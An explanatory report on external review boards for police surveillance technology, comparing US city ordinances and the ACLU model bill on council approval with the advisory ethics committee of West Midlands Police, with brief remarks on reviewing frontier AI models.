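# External review boards with power to approve or block AI, in policing and for frontier models

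## What a review board is and what powers it can hold

An external review board is a body outside the organisation that wants to use a technology. It examines the technology before the organisation uses it, and either advises on whether to go ahead or makes the decision itself. Before the police department of Oakland, California, can use a network of cameras that record passing number plates, a volunteer board called the Privacy Advisory Commission reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, and the elected city council then votes. In December 2025 the council voted 7–1 to keep nearly 300 such cameras under a $2.25 million contract. The city had still not executed the contract eight months later, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026).

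Since 2016 more than twenty US jurisdictions have passed a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires public review, and usually a council vote, before a city agency buys or uses surveillance technology. Many draw on a model bill by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that launched its Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) campaign in 2016. Far fewer places have a review board. Rebecca Williams compared sixteen of these laws in *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* (Belfer Center, 2021) and found independent review only in Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco and Seattle. San Diego has since added a board. In most of the other places the council relies on the agency's own papers and whatever residents bring to the hearing.

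Oakland's board grew out of opposition to a city surveillance project. The law professor Vincent Southerland, in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, recounts how residents learned in 2013 that the city was building a Domain Awareness Center, a $10.9 million system meant to combine more than 700 cameras, plate readers and gunshot detectors into one live feed. After months of protest, the council limited the project to the port and the airport and set up a citizens' committee to write its privacy policy. Two years later it created the permanent commission. Southerland wants police to lose these tools altogether, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the boards work, but he bases his account of their membership and powers on the ordinances and bylaws.

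### The tools under review

A licence plate reader photographs every passing plate, records the time and place, and checks the plate against lists. The cameras sit on poles or patrol cars and send their records to a central server, which police can search later to work out where a car has been. Facial recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face. Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crime is likely, or which people are likely to have some connection with it. Oakland's legal definition excludes programs that only map past crimes. Gunshot detectors use networks of microphones to pick up bangs and estimate where they came from. Drones carry cameras over streets and crowds. A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after a brand name, imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location.

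The ordinances cover almost any device or software that can collect or analyse information about an identifiable person or group, whether or not it uses AI. Wording this broad sometimes includes unexpected things. Cambridge, Massachusetts, filed a report on Tweetdeck, a program for reading Twitter, and San Francisco had to amend its definition of facial recognition after realising that it covered city staff's iPhones, as Williams noted for the Belfer Center.

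A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is harder for a board to review than a plate reader. A plate reader does one job in a known place, so a reviewer can ask what it is for and who will see the data. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on a computer, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Its owner, usually a private company, may also use it internally long before the public sees it. Deployment means putting a tool or model to use, including this internal use.

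### The model bill, step by step

The 2024 version of the ACLU's model bill, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties*, requires an agency to get the council's approval before it applies for a grant, invites proposals from vendors, accepts or borrows a device, or uses a tool it already has for a new purpose. The requirement also covers free equipment, which matters because police departments often get these tools through the federal government or directly from vendors, and a rule that applied only to purchases would miss many of them.

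The agency then files two documents. The impact report explains how the tool works, what it is for, where the agency will use it, what it costs, how it might harm civil rights and how the agency will prevent that. The use policy states which uses are permitted and which are forbidden, how long the agency will keep the data, who else may see it, and what sanctions follow a breach. The agency must also explain why the retention period is no longer than absolutely necessary. Both documents go on the city's website at least 21 days before a public hearing, where residents can speak or submit written comments.

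The cities give boards a larger role in making recommendations than the ACLU's model bill does. The ACLU's advisory committee writes general guidance once a year and does not review each tool, while Oakland's commission reviews every new request. Under the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), the commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the proposed use policy, and city staff must give the council any changes the commission proposes. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff may go to the council without one.

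The council votes last. Under the model bill, it may approve a proposal only if it finds that the tool's benefits are greater than its costs, that the plan protects people's rights and liberties, and that police use of the tool will neither discriminate nor have a disparate impact on any community. Read literally, the requirement on disparate impact would rule out many police tools, since police do not patrol all neighbourhoods equally. Perhaps for that reason, none of the sixteen places in the Belfer Center comparison had adopted the model's language on disparate impact in full. Oakland kept the findings on costs and rights and added a finding that no alternative with a lower cost or a smaller effect on civil liberties would work as well. Seattle's law sets no standard for its council's decision.

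After approval, the agency must report each year on how it used the tool, with whom it shared data, what complaints it received, whether anyone broke the use policy and what the tool cost. The council then applies the same test again, and if the tool fails, the council must end its use or change the rules. Annual reporting is the step agencies most easily neglect. Of the fifteen jurisdictions that required annual reports, Williams could find 2020 reports for only five. Councils can also reduce these duties later. In July 2026 San Francisco's supervisors voted 7–4 for a 362-page ordinance that changes a number of reporting requirements, including some on surveillance, according to Mission Local (2026).

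Every version needs a rule for emergencies. The model bill allows unapproved use only in response to a state of emergency that a government has publicly declared. City laws tend to be looser. Oakland's lets the police use an unapproved tool if they judge in good faith at the time that it is required by an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or by the threatened destruction of evidence about such an emergency. They may also use unapproved tools at some events that draw 10,000 people or more. They must stop when the emergency or event ends, return anything they borrowed within seven days unless the council approves it or grants an extension, and report to the commission at its next meeting. Fourteen of the sixteen laws that Williams compared had similar exceptions. Even the *Surveillance Technology and Community Safety Ordinance* of Sebastopol, a small city north of San Francisco,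 has a section on temporary acquisition in exigent circumstances.

Finally, the model bill lets any person sue over a violation, even someone the police have not watched. The court may order the agency to stop or may exclude the resulting evidence from a trial. If the plaintiff wins, the city pays their legal fees. Someone who knowingly breaks the law commits a misdemeanour and risks a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. Cities have mostly adopted the right to sue without the other provisions. Ten of the sixteen laws let residents sue, but only two excluded evidence from unlawful surveillance. In Oakland, anyone may seek a court order, and a person whose data the city collected unlawfully can claim damages of at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

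Britain has no equivalent procedure. A force that wants outside review arranges it itself, as West Midlands Police did in 2019 with a data ethics committee, later renamed an ethics panel. The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees it. Those two make the decisions. A resident who objects to a tool can still go to court over privacy or equality law, but not over the lack of a council vote, which the law does not require.

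### From comment to revocation

"Review" can therefore mean very different powers, ranked here from weakest to strongest. The weakest is the power to comment, which means seeing a plan and putting an opinion on the record. New York City offers little more than this. Its 2020 law makes the police disclose their surveillance tools, but it was the only one of the sixteen laws in the Belfer Center comparison that did not provide for review by an elected body.

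An advisory board has firmer power because the decision-maker must receive its recommendation and, in Oakland, consider it before voting. The decision-maker still doesn't have to follow it. According to Southerland, none of the four US boards can bind the council or make the police do what it asks. Berkeley's ordinance lists "approving" among the things its board may do with a proposal, but the board cannot veto the proposal, only advise on it.

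A body with the power to attach conditions can, for example, approve plate readers only if the police delete the records after a set number of days. In the US cities, the conditions are in the use policy and bind the police once the council adopts them. Boards draft or propose many of these conditions but cannot impose any. A good advisory board may have the most influence here, because a council member can accept a change to a retention period far more easily than a refusal of the whole tool.

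A board may also have the power to delay a decision, and the effect depends on whether police can use the tool while they wait. Oakland's commission can hold up a new tool for 90 days. For tools already in use when the ordinance took effect, delay can favor the police, because they may generally keep using them until the council votes. However, if the commission misses its 90-day deadline and the council then lets four meetings pass without approving the tool, police must stop using it. Under the ACLU's model bill, delay works against the police. An agency has 120 days to submit its existing tools, and it must stop using any tool the council has not approved within 180 days of submission.

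The power of refusal, also called approval power or a veto, is the legal authority to keep a tool from being bought, used or released until the holder approves it. In the four cities, the elected council holds this power. San Francisco's council is called the Board of Supervisors. Councils can also refuse a whole class of tools in advance. Oakland has banned predictive policing and the use of facial recognition and similar biometric software by its own staff, so the commission does not have to consider these tools one by one.

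Revocation withdraws a tool the council has already approved. On paper it follows from the annual report, and Oakland's commission may recommend it. It is probably the hardest power to use, because by then the city has paid for the equipment and detectives have built it into their work. A body that can refuse tools but not revoke them has to decide correctly at the start, based on what the agency and the vendor say the tool will do.

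### Who sits on the board, and when it acts

In *The Institutional Design of Community Control*, Rahman and Simonson (2020) propose three questions for any body that claims to give residents a say: what authority it has, who sits on it, and when it acts. On authority, they distinguish power over a decision from input into it. Their shorter essay of the same title gives an example from Chicago, where activists rejected police "community" meetings as only a way of collecting opinions and demanded an elected council with control over the department's leadership and rules. Rahman and Simonson are law professors who want power to move towards heavily policed communities. Their questions are also useful to people who do not share that aim, though someone who cares more about technical competence will judge the answers differently.

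All four US boards are advisory, but their memberships have little in common. The table is based on Southerland's research, which dates from early 2022.

| City | Body | Who appoints | Who may sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Privacy Advisory Commission, nine seats | The mayor, with the council's consent | Volunteers with a record of interest in privacy; six must live in the city; no elected officials |
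| Seattle | Community Surveillance Working Group, seven seats | The mayor names four, the council three | Volunteers; at least five must represent groups that serve heavily surveilled communities |
| Berkeley | Police Accountability Board, nine seats | The mayor and council | Residents; no serving police officers or city employees |
| San Francisco | Privacy and Surveillance Advisory Board, eight seats | The chair of the city's technology committee | Nearly all city officials, with one public member |

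Rahman and Simonson would check the right-hand column for whether people with little political power have a guaranteed place and whether members are independent of the officials they review. Seattle's ordinance has the strongest guarantee, but a guarantee does little when seats go unfilled, and in early 2022 three of the seven were empty. The four remaining members were two people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, a law firm investigator who was also studying law, and a manager at Amazon.

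The bylaws of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission reserve places for a privacy lawyer, an accountant, a software or security professional, a member of an open-government group, and someone from law enforcement who has used surveillance equipment, with no more than two of each. Early members included a Berkeley law professor, a former Oakland police officer, a 25-year-old Muslim activist and the 85-year-old founder of a Unix user group. By October 2024 the commission had nine seats, one for each of the city's seven districts, one at-large and one for a mayoral representative. Its *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2024) listed one seat as vacant. Berkeley gave the work to its general police oversight board rather than a specialist body, and the board's members also deal with the rest of the police department's policies and practices.

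San Francisco's advisory board is an exception. It is a subcommittee of the Committee on Information Technology, on which 15 of the 17 members are city officials. The subcommittee itself included the deputy city administrator, the chief information security officer and the research director of the juvenile probation department, and its only outsider was a privacy lawyer. The officials may well understand a database contract better than a volunteer would, but they work for the same city government as the departments whose requests they review, so it is hard to call the board external. The subcommittee advises the technology committee, which then advises the supervisors, who make the decision. In 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors shifted the drafting of use policies from the technology committee to the departments that use the tools, so the police now write the first draft of their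 own rules.

Review boards can act at different stages. Rahman and Simonson call a decision "upstream" if it shapes the whole system and "downstream" if it settles one case after others have made the large choices. A vote on a single camera contract is well downstream, because by then the police have picked the tool and the vendor and often found the money. Oakland's ordinance requires staff to notify the commission's chair before they seek funds or invite proposals for a new tool, so that the commission can get involved earlier. For a frontier model, the corresponding choice is whether review begins before training, before the company's own staff start using the model, or only before public release.

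A board can also review a technology long before the body with veto power decides on it. San Francisco's advisory board held hearings on the police department's plan for electronic location trackers in June and July 2024, and the technology committee endorsed the policy that September. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors, which holds the veto, acted on that advice more than a year later, in a 2026 ordinance.

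## The case for approval by elected councils

The ACLU's campaign rests on the idea that new equipment gives police new powers, so people who answer to voters should decide whether police may have it. An officer on a street corner can write down number plates, but a camera network that keeps every plate for a month lets police work out where someone sleeps and which clinic they visit, and a department can get one with a purchase order. Under the campaign's guiding principles, which Southerland sets out, residents and their elected officials should make this decision, and police should not make it "unilaterally". Chad Marlow, one of the campaign's architects, argued in 2016 that freedom and privacy are far safer when "the public and their democratically elected representatives" make these decisions in the open.

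Courts can also set limits, but they usually hear about a tool only after police have used it on somebody. Although the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, the Supreme Court has been reluctant to find a privacy interest in what people do in public. In recent years it has offered more protection against long-term tracking, though some lower courts have read those rulings narrowly. When Anchorage, Alaska, debated plate readers in November 2026, the municipal attorney told the Assembly, the city's elected council, that most courts do not treat their use as a search. She called a contrary federal ruling in Oklahoma "an outlier", according to Alaska News' *Anchorage passes surveillance rules, rejects new limits on plate reader searches* (2026). The law professors Barry Friedman and Maria Ponomarenko call the alternative to relying on courts "democratic policing",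 in which legislatures authorise police practices and the public has a say in the rules.

Police secrecy about surveillance technology strengthens the case for council approval. Baltimore's police had nondisclosure agreements with the federal government that kept officers from describing their cell-site simulator even in court, and Michigan's state police used similar devices for more than a decade without telling the public. To find out what police own, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has compiled a public database with the University of Nevada, Reno. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), an early survey of the local laws, reports that by December 2020 the database listed more than 6,300 instances of police using advanced surveillance technology. EFF also belonged to the coalition of more than two dozen groups behind San Francisco's 2019 ordinance,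 which the coalition praised for giving the community "a seat at the table".

An advisory role carries less power than a vote, and supporters sometimes fail to distinguish the two. When Oakland passed its ordinance, the ACLU of Northern California announced that every surveillance technology would need "review and approval" by the Privacy Advisory Commission and the city council. The commission reviews each technology and advises the council, which alone can approve it.

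### Review before the money is spent

Oakland's Domain Awareness Center, the camera project that led to the commission, shows why the campaign wants review to start so early. The project began with a 2008 federal grant to protect the port against terrorism and was supposed to cover only the port and its airport, but it grew into a plan for the whole city. Internal messages showed that city staff cared more about using it to watch political protests than about reducing crime. By the time residents found out, the city was already building it. When the council cut the project back, it also barred the center from using facial recognition and plate readers.

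Southerland describes Brian Hofer as a casual observer with no training in the subject who walked into City Hall in 2013 to oppose the project. Hofer later chaired the commission, ran a non-profit called Secure Justice that campaigns against state abuse of power, and co-wrote five of the Bay Area's surveillance ordinances. He told Southerland that he thought ordinances were the most politically viable way to get any oversight of these tools. That probably explains why the laws regulate surveillance but mostly do not forbid it.

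The ordinances are meant to have the public debate a tool before anyone has a contract to defend. In San Francisco, a department needs the Board of Supervisors' approval, by ordinance, before it seeks funds for a surveillance tool. In Boston, the council must approve a tool before a department funds it, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. Boston also restricted what schools may tell the police about students. The council added that rule after reports that school police had shared information with Boston police, who passed it to federal immigration authorities, and that a student was deported as a result. A department that judges a tool by the cases it solves has little reason to weigh such a harm.

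Anchorage did this in the opposite order. In September 2025 its Assembly approved a five-year contract worth about $11.8 million with Axon Enterprise, a police technology company, for a crime centre built to take up to 750 camera feeds. The Assembly did not pass rules for the centre until November 2026. Elected members did approve the purchase, but by the time they debated limits, the city had bought the system, and the police chief could object that each limit would interfere with work already under way.

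### Why the power to refuse matters

Supporters also argue that an agency gives better answers to a body that can reject its request. A department can file a vague report and buy the tool anyway if a board can only comment, but a council with the power to refuse may block the tool because the report is vague. The ACLU's principles accordingly require police to describe each technology and its proposed uses in enough detail for the public to debate the specifics. The council can send back a report that lacks detail, and under most of these laws the police can't use a new tool in the meantime.

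The history of civilian complaint boards, which review allegations of police misconduct, offers some support for requiring approval rather than just advice. A 2014 study of the fifty largest US police departments found only six such boards with disciplinary authority. The others could only make recommendations, and a police chief or city official made the decision. Southerland judges the boards largely ineffective and blames their lack of power and independence. The comparison is imperfect, because deciding whether an officer broke a rule differs from deciding whether a city should own a drone, but it suggests that advice alone does little to constrain police.

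A council's power to refuse purchases also gives police a reason to hide them, which weakens the argument. In 2012 activists in Seattle discovered that the police had acquired two drones, a network of 30 waterfront cameras and a downtown wireless network capable of tracking phones, all without public notice. The council responded in 2013 with an ordinance requiring its approval before any purchase of surveillance equipment. Several months after the law took effect, an activist learned that the police had submitted nothing for review. In 2016 reporters revealed that the department had secretly acquired Geofeedia, a program that monitors social media posts and locates the people who write them. The department conceded that this might have broken the 2013 law, and the city's chief technology officer agreed.

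Seattle's council had a veto but got no answers from police for three years. In 2017 the city replaced the law with one that covered more kinds of technology and gave the public a larger part in the review. A veto improves the answers only when police expect someone to notice a missing one, which is why the right to sue and the annual report are so important to the ACLU's model.

### The results supporters point to

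Supporters' best example comes from Oakland. While reviewing a crime-analysis tool, the city's Privacy Advisory Commission found that it contained a predictive function. Such software often bundles several functions, and a council member voting on a program that helps analysts search police records would have no obvious reason to ask whether it also makes forecasts. In January 2021, after the commission's finding, the city council banned predictive policing tools as a class, along with biometric surveillance.

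It's less clear how much of the credit belongs to the council's power to approve individual tools. The commission had no veto when it found the function, and a city can pass a ban without an approval system. DeGroff and Cahn report that in December 2020 the New Orleans council banned facial recognition, predictive policing and cell-site simulators after dropping a general approval process from the same bill. Oakland's system seems to have added a group of people whose job was to read the documents, and a council willing to listen to them.

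Supporters also cite a proposed grant for private cameras in Oakland's Chinatown. After the proposal met opposition, its backers withdrew it and the money went to street lighting. If the aim was to make people safer on the street, this supports the democratic argument, since public discussion led to another way to spend the money. A count of council refusals would omit this case, because the council never had to refuse the proposal.

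In Seattle, the benefit was disclosure. The inventory that the city compiled under its ordinance revealed a traffic system that tracked Wi-Fi devices. Such systems measure travel times by recognising the same phone at successive points along a road, which helps set traffic lights but also records where phones have been. The public had learned about the police department's earlier wireless network from activists and the press, whereas the city itself disclosed the traffic system. A law that applied only to the police might well not have covered that system, because few people think of traffic management as surveillance. But an inventory requires only a duty to disclose, which New York imposes on its police without giving its council a veto.

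The weakest result concerns cell-site simulators. A member of the public said at a meeting that Oakland police had used them dozens of times in 2007 and only three times since the ordinance passed in 2018. No police log or audit supports these figures. Even if they are right, they compare a single year with a period that began eleven years later. California started requiring a warrant for most uses of these devices in 2016, and police can often get a phone's location from the phone company instead. The ordinance may have discouraged some use, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

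Nashville better illustrates what a required vote can do. Its law requires council approval for certain surveillance technologies. When a council member proposed license plate readers with police support, immigrant rights groups, racial justice advocates and the local police oversight board joined a debate that lasted months. The council shelved the proposal in April 2021 and deferred another vote that September. By the end of the year, the oversight board had voted to oppose the readers. The law gave opponents time and a place to argue, but it didn't settle the matter, since the police could keep seeking approval.

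Southerland, who spoke to many of the people involved, found "scant evidence" that the ordinances had been central to stopping police technology, apart from outright bans. He wants the tools gone, so he holds the ordinances to a high standard. Someone who thinks a council should be free to approve the tools would not count an informed approval as a failure. On that view, the system worked when Oakland voted in 2025 to keep its plate readers, even though many of the system's founders would have voted against keeping them.

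### How the laws spread in 2026

In early 2021 DeGroff and Cahn counted at least 25 local governments with laws on police technology. Thirteen had banned facial recognition to some degree, 15 had broader rules on buying or using surveillance tools, and some had both. More cities took up the idea in 2026, often during disputes over Flock Safety, which supplies license plate readers. The new laws differ considerably in how much power they give the council.

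In early August, the city council of Urbana, Illinois, voted 7–1 to require its approval before any city department acquires or uses a new surveillance tool, including drones and devices for getting into locked phones (IPM Newsroom, *Urbana enacts ordinance to require council approval for use of surveillance technology*). The rule also applies to new police databases (WAND-TV, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*). Departments may use a tool for 30 days without approval in an emergency, and body-worn cameras required by state law are exempt. One of the ordinance's stated reasons is the likelihood that federal agencies will get hold of any data the city stores.

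Shirese Hursey cast the only vote against the ordinance, saying she could not support it "in good conscience". She argued that it would slow the city's response to crime and that Black and lower-income residents would suffer most. The ACLU argues on behalf of many of the same people, because police surveillance falls on them disproportionately. A council vote can't establish what those residents want, but this one required Hursey and her colleagues to debate the question in public and put their names to a decision.

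Austin, Texas, adopted its ordinance on 23 April. Departments must prepare a privacy impact assessment for any surveillance technology they want to acquire or put to a new use, GovTech reports. In February, the city considered a draft resolution that called for council approval before departments accept grants or donations for such tools, which would prevent projects from starting the way Oakland's port project did. The sponsor, council member Vela, conceded in *Item 29*, a message to colleagues before the vote, that they would still have to answer the hard questions themselves, but wrote that the ordinance would give them reliable information for doing so.

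Under Anchorage's police surveillance ordinance, which passed 11–1, the Assembly mostly receives reports. The ordinance covers drones and AI programs as well as plate readers, according to Hughes (2026), in *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance*. It requires the Assembly's approval only for contracts that would "materially expand" surveillance capability, as Alaska News describes it, and someone will have to decide what counts as material. The police must have written policies, and each June the city must publish figures on plate reader hits and the arrests that followed. However, the detailed rules stay in department policy, which the police chief can change after telling the Assembly. Members voted 7–5 against requiring a warrant, probable cause or an emergency before police search plate records. They also declined to write the department's 14-day limit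 on keeping those records into law, so the chief could lengthen it without a vote.

Pflugerville, a city near Austin, passed its SAFE Act in October after cancelling a Flock contract. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) describes the act as tightening oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing. That could mean a council veto or a duty to report, so Pflugerville is not a clear example of either. Cincinnati is at an earlier stage. Its council adopted a motion on 10 September to create guidelines for plate readers, cameras and drones (Steffen, 2026, *City council is looking to restrict surveillance technology in Cincinnati. Here's how*), but the motion did not itself set up a new approval system.

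Alexandria, Virginia, took up a resolution based on an ACLU framework while its Flock cameras were switched off but still on their poles (Belmore, 2026, *City Council to take up surveillance technology resolution Nov. 24*). The council moved the new rules forward on Nov. 24 (Yurrita, 2026, *Alexandria leaders moves forward with new rules for oversight of police surveillance*). In Bloomington, Indiana, the city's sustainability advisory body recommended the ACLU's model bill, arguing that residents need to feel safe attending public meetings. The council went further on one technology and banned all plate readers in October (Indiana Daily Student, 2026, *Bloomington City Council bans Flock, all automated license plate reader technology*). The ban spares the council from reviewing plate-reader contracts one at a time, but it doesn't cover new kinds of surveillance tools.

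### Counting the proposals nobody makes

Supporters believe that much of the ordinances' effect comes before any vote, because a police department that expects a hostile hearing may never ask for the tool. This is plausible, and it would mean that the public record understates what the laws achieve, but it is very hard to check. The ACLU's model bill requires the council to publish how many requests it received, approved, rejected and modified each year. Those figures omit any request that a police chief dropped after a private conversation. So if a council approves every request, its approval rate doesn't show whether it is a rubber stamp or has deterred the worst proposals.

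Even when officials publicly withdraw a proposal, it is hard to show that an ordinance was the cause. *Austin surveillance guidelines passed* (Thompson, 2026) reports that city staff twice withdrew a $2 million contract for security trailers around Austin's parks after residents objected, in summer 2025 and again on 5 February 2026. Both withdrawals came before the city had its surveillance ordinance. The contract did need the council's authorisation, so the prospect of an ordinary spending vote may have been enough to make staff withdraw it. In New York, public anger alone made the police give up a robot dog called Digidog in 2021. By then they had used it about half a dozen times, including in a public housing building. A system of prior approval would have allowed the public to argue about the robot before the police first used it.

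Cities that pass surveillance ordinances tend to have more residents who object to surveillance, so their police might propose fewer tools even without the law. A fair test would compare the tools police sought before and after an ordinance with those police sought in similar cities without one. It would need council votes as well as internal emails and grant applications, which police departments seldom publish.

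## The case for independent advice without a veto

A city council usually votes on a surveillance tool after the police have chosen it, when it is late to ask whether the software should have been trained on different data. Supporters of advisory review want independent experts to examine a tool while its developers are still working on it, and to publish their advice. They accept that the police may ignore the advice, because they expect a good argument made during development to change more than a later vote would.

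People in British policing often use the term "critical friend" for an independent adviser without a veto. The ACLU expects police to answer questions better when the questioner can refuse the tool. Supporters of the critical friend can reply that data scientists will admit a model's weaknesses more readily to people who want to help fix them than to people who may block the project. Both claims are plausible. A force could well give better answers to a board with a veto when it badly wants a contract approved, but be more open with an adviser about an early experiment.

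The contrast with voting is also a little overstated, since American councils attach conditions too. But those conditions mostly govern how police use a vendor's finished product. West Midlands Police employs its own data scientists, who can act on technical advice by removing a variable from a model and rebuilding it.

### How the West Midlands committee works

The force set up its Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build tools for tasks such as finding crime hotspots, identifying people in criminal networks and estimating who is likely to reoffend. A year later the office of the police and crime commissioner created the data ethics committee to advise on the lab's projects. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first specialist committee of its kind in UK policing.

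Its members are volunteers, including academics in law, computer science, philosophy and safeguarding, lay people, and people from the force, the commissioner's office and other police bodies. They meet every three months. Before each meeting they receive briefing papers, the previous minutes and a tracker of earlier projects with the committee's questions and recommendations. The lab's data scientists present a project, sometimes with the senior officer responsible for it, and take questions. The members then deliberate without the presenters.

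The committee can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information, or advise on whether to continue with something already in use. The commissioner's office publishes most of the papers and minutes but leaves out material it considers sensitive.

The committee can recommend rejecting a proposal, but the chief constable has the final say on operational decisions. The committee has no budget, powers or independent existence, and the police and crime commissioner's office provides its secretariat. That office may not last, since the government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

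The committee's terms of reference are much broader than its powers. Members should ask whether the data is good enough, whether the tool will discriminate against anyone, whether the police need it, and whether using it is proportionate. In human rights law, proportionate means roughly that the benefit justifies the intrusion and that no less intrusive method would work.

### What changed after the committee gave advice

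Oswald and her colleagues spent six months studying whether any of this made a difference. They interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the lab and the police, and ten representatives of community groups. They read the published papers and minutes for all but the latest of the committee's 20 meetings up to July 2024. They also observed two of the lab's tools: a test version of an offender management tool and a planner that forecasts monthly changes in reported crime.

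Marion Oswald, who led the study, had chaired the committee since it began, so she was partly assessing her own work. The team tried to limit this conflict by having a different researcher make contact when one of them already knew someone. Much of the evidence still comes from participants' memories, and the study did not include a force without a committee for comparison.

The best-known case is Most Serious Violence, a project of the National Data Analytics Solution, which the Home Office funded to develop analytical tools for police across the country. The model was meant to predict whether a named person would commit an offence with a gun or a knife within two years. An interviewee from the lab and police group recalled offering the committee a 54 per cent prediction and being told repeatedly that it was not good enough. If that figure was the share of flagged people who would go on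 to offend, almost half the people officers visited because of the model would not have done so.

The code then turned out to contain an error, and the true figure was "much, much less". The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's concerns. Nothing in the study suggests that the committee found the error. Its members objected to the model even at the accuracy its developers claimed, which is encouraging, because volunteers who meet four times a year will seldom find bugs. But the error might have ended the project without them. A body with a veto could also have refused the model, so the case is better evidence for having independent experts than for denying them a veto.

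The offender management tool is a better example of what a yes-or-no vote might miss. It gives each offender a harm score, based on how recent, frequent and serious their crimes are, and forecasts whether they will commit high-harm crime in the next two years. The lab had planned to include stop-and-search records. One police interviewee explained that these records can be accurate and still biased, because officers disproportionately stop people from one group. The record of a search that found nothing may reflect police suspicion more than actual offending.

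After the committee raised its concerns, the lab removed data on searches that had found nothing. The briefing papers confirm the change, and another interviewee from the lab and police group said that removing data over such concerns had not made the model less accurate or effective. A city council would have struggled to find this variable among the model's inputs, and rejecting the whole tool because of it would have been a clumsy remedy. The advice was also easy to follow if the police really lost nothing by doing so.

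The lab had left ethnicity out of the model, but the committee also asked whether the remaining variables could together act as a "back door" to it. The lab tested whether it could work out a person's ethnicity from those variables and reported that it could not. The interviewee who described the test found such questions useful but said they didn't fundamentally change the product.

### The dispute over suspect data

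The committee and the lab did not settle the harder question of data about suspects, people whom the police have officially flagged as such but who have not been charged or prosecuted. One committee member remembered advising the lab to build the offender tool only from records of people facing charges. The published papers suggest that the lab excluded people who were only suspects from both the original model and the version it rebuilt between July 2019 and January 2020.

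In November 2022 the committee received an internal evaluation that recommended using the data after all. The lab reasoned that offender managers already used such information in their own decisions, and that it could help them find chances to prevent further crime. The committee was uneasy and asked for clarification. In June 2024 the lab again proposed adding suspect data, this time to the harm score. It expected more accurate scores in some cases and hoped that the latest rebuild would reduce the tool's false alarms.

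Some members feared the change would undermine the presumption of innocence, greatly increase the number of people marked as high risk and add to the police's workload. The committee asked for assurance about anyone the tool might flag based only on data about suspects. The two sides were still discussing it when the study came out that September.

A supporter of advisory review could call this a success because the committee reconsidered its position when the lab had new evidence, instead of treating the matter as settled by a vote in 2019. But the members cannot make a refusal final, so the lab can keep making the same request. The chief constable could also have ended the discussion at any time by approving the data against their advice.

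### When staff treat advice as permission

The committee had some influence even before it saw a proposal. One interviewee from the lab group described telling colleagues that the lab was "not really prepared to stand in front of the Ethics Committee" with a proposal in the form they wanted. Supporters of council votes say that police hold back their worst proposals for fear of a hostile hearing, though they can rarely document it. The interviewee gave a first-hand account of a similar effect from a committee without a veto.

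A police interviewee could not immediately think of a recommendation they had decided to ignore, and remembered many they had acted on. A committee member said the best proof that the police listened was that "numerous projects" had stopped. That probably gives the committee too much credit, since some of the lab's ideas fail for technical reasons. Another member thought the process "wasn't working", because the lab sometimes revised projects without understanding the objection, which left the original problem in place.

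One interviewee from the lab and police group complained that the committee had too much influence. They said finished tools were sitting unused because staff were waiting for permission. "That's just wrong," they added, since the chief constable makes the decisions and the committee exists to give challenging advice. On this account, junior staff had given the committee something close to a veto, which nobody had authorised.

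This contradicts the idea that advice is powerless, but it also removes one of the attractions of an advisory body, which is that someone accountable makes the decision. If a tool goes unused because staff have misunderstood the rules, neither the chief constable nor the commissioner has to defend the delay. Oswald and colleagues suggested a name such as "Advisory Committee" to make the role clearer. The body is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel.

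The police and the committee also disagreed about which questions the members should ask. In a discussion of a model involving drones, some members doubted whether police should use drones at all. An interviewee from the lab and police group objected that the chief constable had already made that decision and the members' job was to advise on how to use drones well. One committee member insisted on the right to comment on anything, because a person who worries about overstepping may leave out something useful.

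The members had a practical reason for asking about operations. At a meeting in July 2021, they complained that they could hardly judge a model's ethics without a clear account of how the force would use it. The lab's data scientists often couldn't give one because other officers would make those decisions later. Supporters of early review tend to overlook that the sooner experts see a tool, the less anyone knows about how it will affect people. The interviewee who complained about permission proposed a sensible remedy, which was to make the officer who wanted the tool come and justify it.

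Some police staff also complained that the committee concentrated on privacy and discrimination and gave too little weight to the crimes a tool might prevent. The state has a duty to protect people's lives, and the published minutes refer expressly to the right to life only once. But they also refer expressly to the right to a fair trial only once, so both the committee's defenders and its critics could ask for a wider discussion.

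### Who can see whether police followed the advice

An advisory board has no veto, so it has to rely partly on publication to influence decisions. Journalists, voters and the commissioner can demand an explanation when a chief constable publicly rejects good advice, but only if they can find out what happened to it.

In the West Midlands, Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically recorded, project by project, whether the police had followed the committee's recommendations. Even committee members were unsure. One hoped that the committee was making a real difference but said, "I, as a committee member, can't actually see that". Another thought there was a "tiny chance" that some apparently stalled projects were going ahead without anyone telling the committee.

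Projects that went into use had no set date for returning to the committee. The lab occasionally updated members, often when they asked. One member said that after signing off on a project, the committee never really went back to check whether the tool had targeted the wrong people. The committee also sometimes sent the lab a standard recommendation without giving reasons. The data scientists then had to work out the concern from the minutes, and on rare occasions they got it wrong.

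Publishing a committee's papers also does little to make the public aware of it. Most of the community representatives had not heard of the committee, and those who had were unsure what it did. One said of the minutes, "I'd be surprised if you'd spoken to anybody who's read those." Community groups were much more familiar with the local panels that watch videos of stop-and-search encounters, and saw them as a more direct use of their time.

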